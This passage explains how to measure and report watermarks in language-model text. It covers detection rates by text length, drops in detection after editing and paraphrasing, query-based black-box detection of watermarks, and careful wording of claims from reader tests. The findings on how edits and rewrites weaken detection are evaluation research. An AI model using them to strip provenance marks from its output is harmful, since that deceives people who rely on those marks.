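| Watermark and text | Length in tokens | False-positive rate | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, psychology content | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain, psychology content | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
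| SynthID-Text, public version, open-ended prose | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, public version, open-ended prose | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
| TextSeal, English answers | 124 on average | 0.1% | 53.6% |
| Red-green, boost of 2, base model | 200 | 0.003% | 99.4% |

Doubling the length of texts raised the share that OpenAI's detector found from 80% to 95%. Longer texts would not help someone reading a non-distortionary watermark without the key, who has a one-in-three chance of guessing right at any length. A reader test therefore can't replace a measurement of the watermark's strength.

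The schemes can't be ranked from this table, because the models and prompts differ. The red-green result, for example, comes from a base model, not a chatbot. Rijo reports that textGrain matched or exceeded SynthID-Text and the other approaches in OpenAI's own tests, but OpenAI gave no figures. OpenAI also said detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where there is less choice of wording.

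Some published figures look better than they would in use. Piet and colleagues measure watermark size, the number of tokens needed to detect a watermark with a 2% false-positive rate. For a red-green scheme on Llama 2, the median was only about 50–60 tokens at commonly used temperatures, so half the texts needed more. They also based each text's size on the shortest opening stretch that passes the test. A detector that tested longer and longer openings and stopped at the first success would wrongly flag many more than 2% of unwatermarked texts. Watermark size is useful for comparing schemes, but it would be misleading as a guide to how well detection works on short texts.

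A fair report also has to include the texts the detector left unclassified. Dathathri and colleagues describe a detector that abstains when it is uncertain, which lets it find 95% of the watermarked texts it does classify, with 1% false positives. It leaves a larger share of short texts unclassified than long ones.

### After editing

In OpenAI's tests, detection fell from about 80% to 17% when someone changed a quarter of the words. People can weaken a watermark this way without knowing which words carry it, so hiding a watermark from readers does not protect it from editing.

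Improving one of the three properties can also worsen the others. In Piet and colleagues' benchmark, basing a scheme's random choices on a longer stretch of preceding text improved the writing, but the detector needed more tokens and edits damaged the watermark more. Improving the result of a reader test in this way therefore makes the watermark weaker.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that after GPT-3.5 or a specialised paraphrasing model had rewritten red-green watermarked text, the detector's AUC was still above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for 600. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random watermarked text higher than a random unwatermarked one. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 may find far fewer than 90% of watermarked texts if the limit on false alarms is strict.

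### Detecting a watermark without the key

A fourth question is whether someone without the key can discover a watermark by analysing many answers. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, by Gloaguen and colleagues, presents query-based tests that detected a range of schemes from the three most popular families of watermarks, as well as SynthID-Text on an open model.

In *Can Watermarked LLMs Be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method. Their method identified almost all the mainstream schemes they tried and seldom flagged models without a watermark. They attribute the schemes' detectability to reuse of the same key, which biases a model's answers consistently, and found that combining several keys made the watermark much harder to identify.

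All of this is consistent with readers scoring at chance, since they see only a few passages. But the claim that readers cannot detect a watermark is much weaker than the claim that nobody can.

"Imperceptibility" has two meanings in this research. Liu and colleagues use it for whether users can find out, by sending prompts, that a service watermarks its text. In the reader tests, it refers to what people notice in a passage. A watermark can have one property without the other. Piet and colleagues use "indistinguishability" for a watermark whose outputs nobody without the key can tell apart from the model's ordinary ones.

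Researchers disagree about how much this third property matters. Many designers aim to preserve the model's probabilities, partly because that should protect quality and keep users from detecting the watermark. Piet and colleagues argue that this isn't essential for prose. Their best red-green scheme can in principle be distinguished from unwatermarked output, given enough text, but it needed fewer tokens for detection than the other schemes at most temperatures and barely lowered rated quality. They consider the property crucial for code, where a single changed token can matter. Their evidence for prose comes from an AI judge's ratings, and a forced-choice test with readers would be a more direct check.

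When readers or these statistical tests find no watermark, there may be none, or there may be one they can't detect. In 2024, an earlier version of the study by Gloaguen and colleagues found no strong evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. Claude 3 probably had none, since Anthropic announced its watermark only in 2026, but the tests alone couldn't have shown that for any of the three models.

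Third-party watermark checks could eventually be useful to regulators. Wang, Ren and colleagues point out in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* that when only the provider can check for a watermark, an auditor has to rely on the provider's claims or obtain access that could compromise the model's security. They propose a framework for third-party verification.

### Wording the results

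The table pairs common results with a claim they support and one that goes too far. The numbers are examples.

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance score from 730 answers, no limit fixed beforehand | "The test found no sign that readers noticed the watermark, but could easily have missed it if they noticed it 5% of the time." | "Readers cannot notice the watermark." |
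| Chance score within a 5% limit, readers notice the controls, detector finds 95% of the passages | "Readers noticed the watermark in fewer than 5% of these passages, and the detector found it in 95%." | "Nobody can tell that the text is watermarked." |
| Chance score, detector finds 15% of the passages | "Readers did not notice a watermark that the detector usually missed too." | "The watermark is strong and invisible." |
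| 40% accuracy with random positions and many prompts | "Readers picked out the watermarked passage more often than by guessing, as if they noticed one in ten." | "The watermark makes the writing worse." |
| Readers prefer each kind of text equally often | "Readers showed no overall preference." | "Readers cannot tell the two apart." |
| Detector finds 95% of unedited passages | "The key holder can find the watermark in 95% of unedited 400-token passages of this kind, with 1% false alarms." | "The watermark catches 95% of AI writing." |
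| Statistical tests find a watermark in a model's answers | "Someone who can query the model many times can learn that it uses a watermark." | "Readers can spot watermarked text." |

A statement of a detector's verdict on one unknown text needs to account for how common watermarked texts are. Like readers' suspicions of AI writing, a detector's alarms are less reliable when the texts it looks for are rare. If a detector flags 80% of watermarked texts and 1% of others, and only 10 of 1,000 texts are watermarked, it will correctly flag about 8 texts and wrongly flag about 10.

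Even a correct detection doesn't prove that a model wrote the text. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. If the detector finds nothing, that doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short for the detector to find a watermark, come from another company's model or have been heavily edited.

A fair summary of Goedecke's quiz is that about 4,700 website visitors picked the SynthID-Text answer 34.4% of the time on ten prompts, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. The summary should also mention that the quiz had no positive controls and that Goedecke's post gives no detector scores for the passages.
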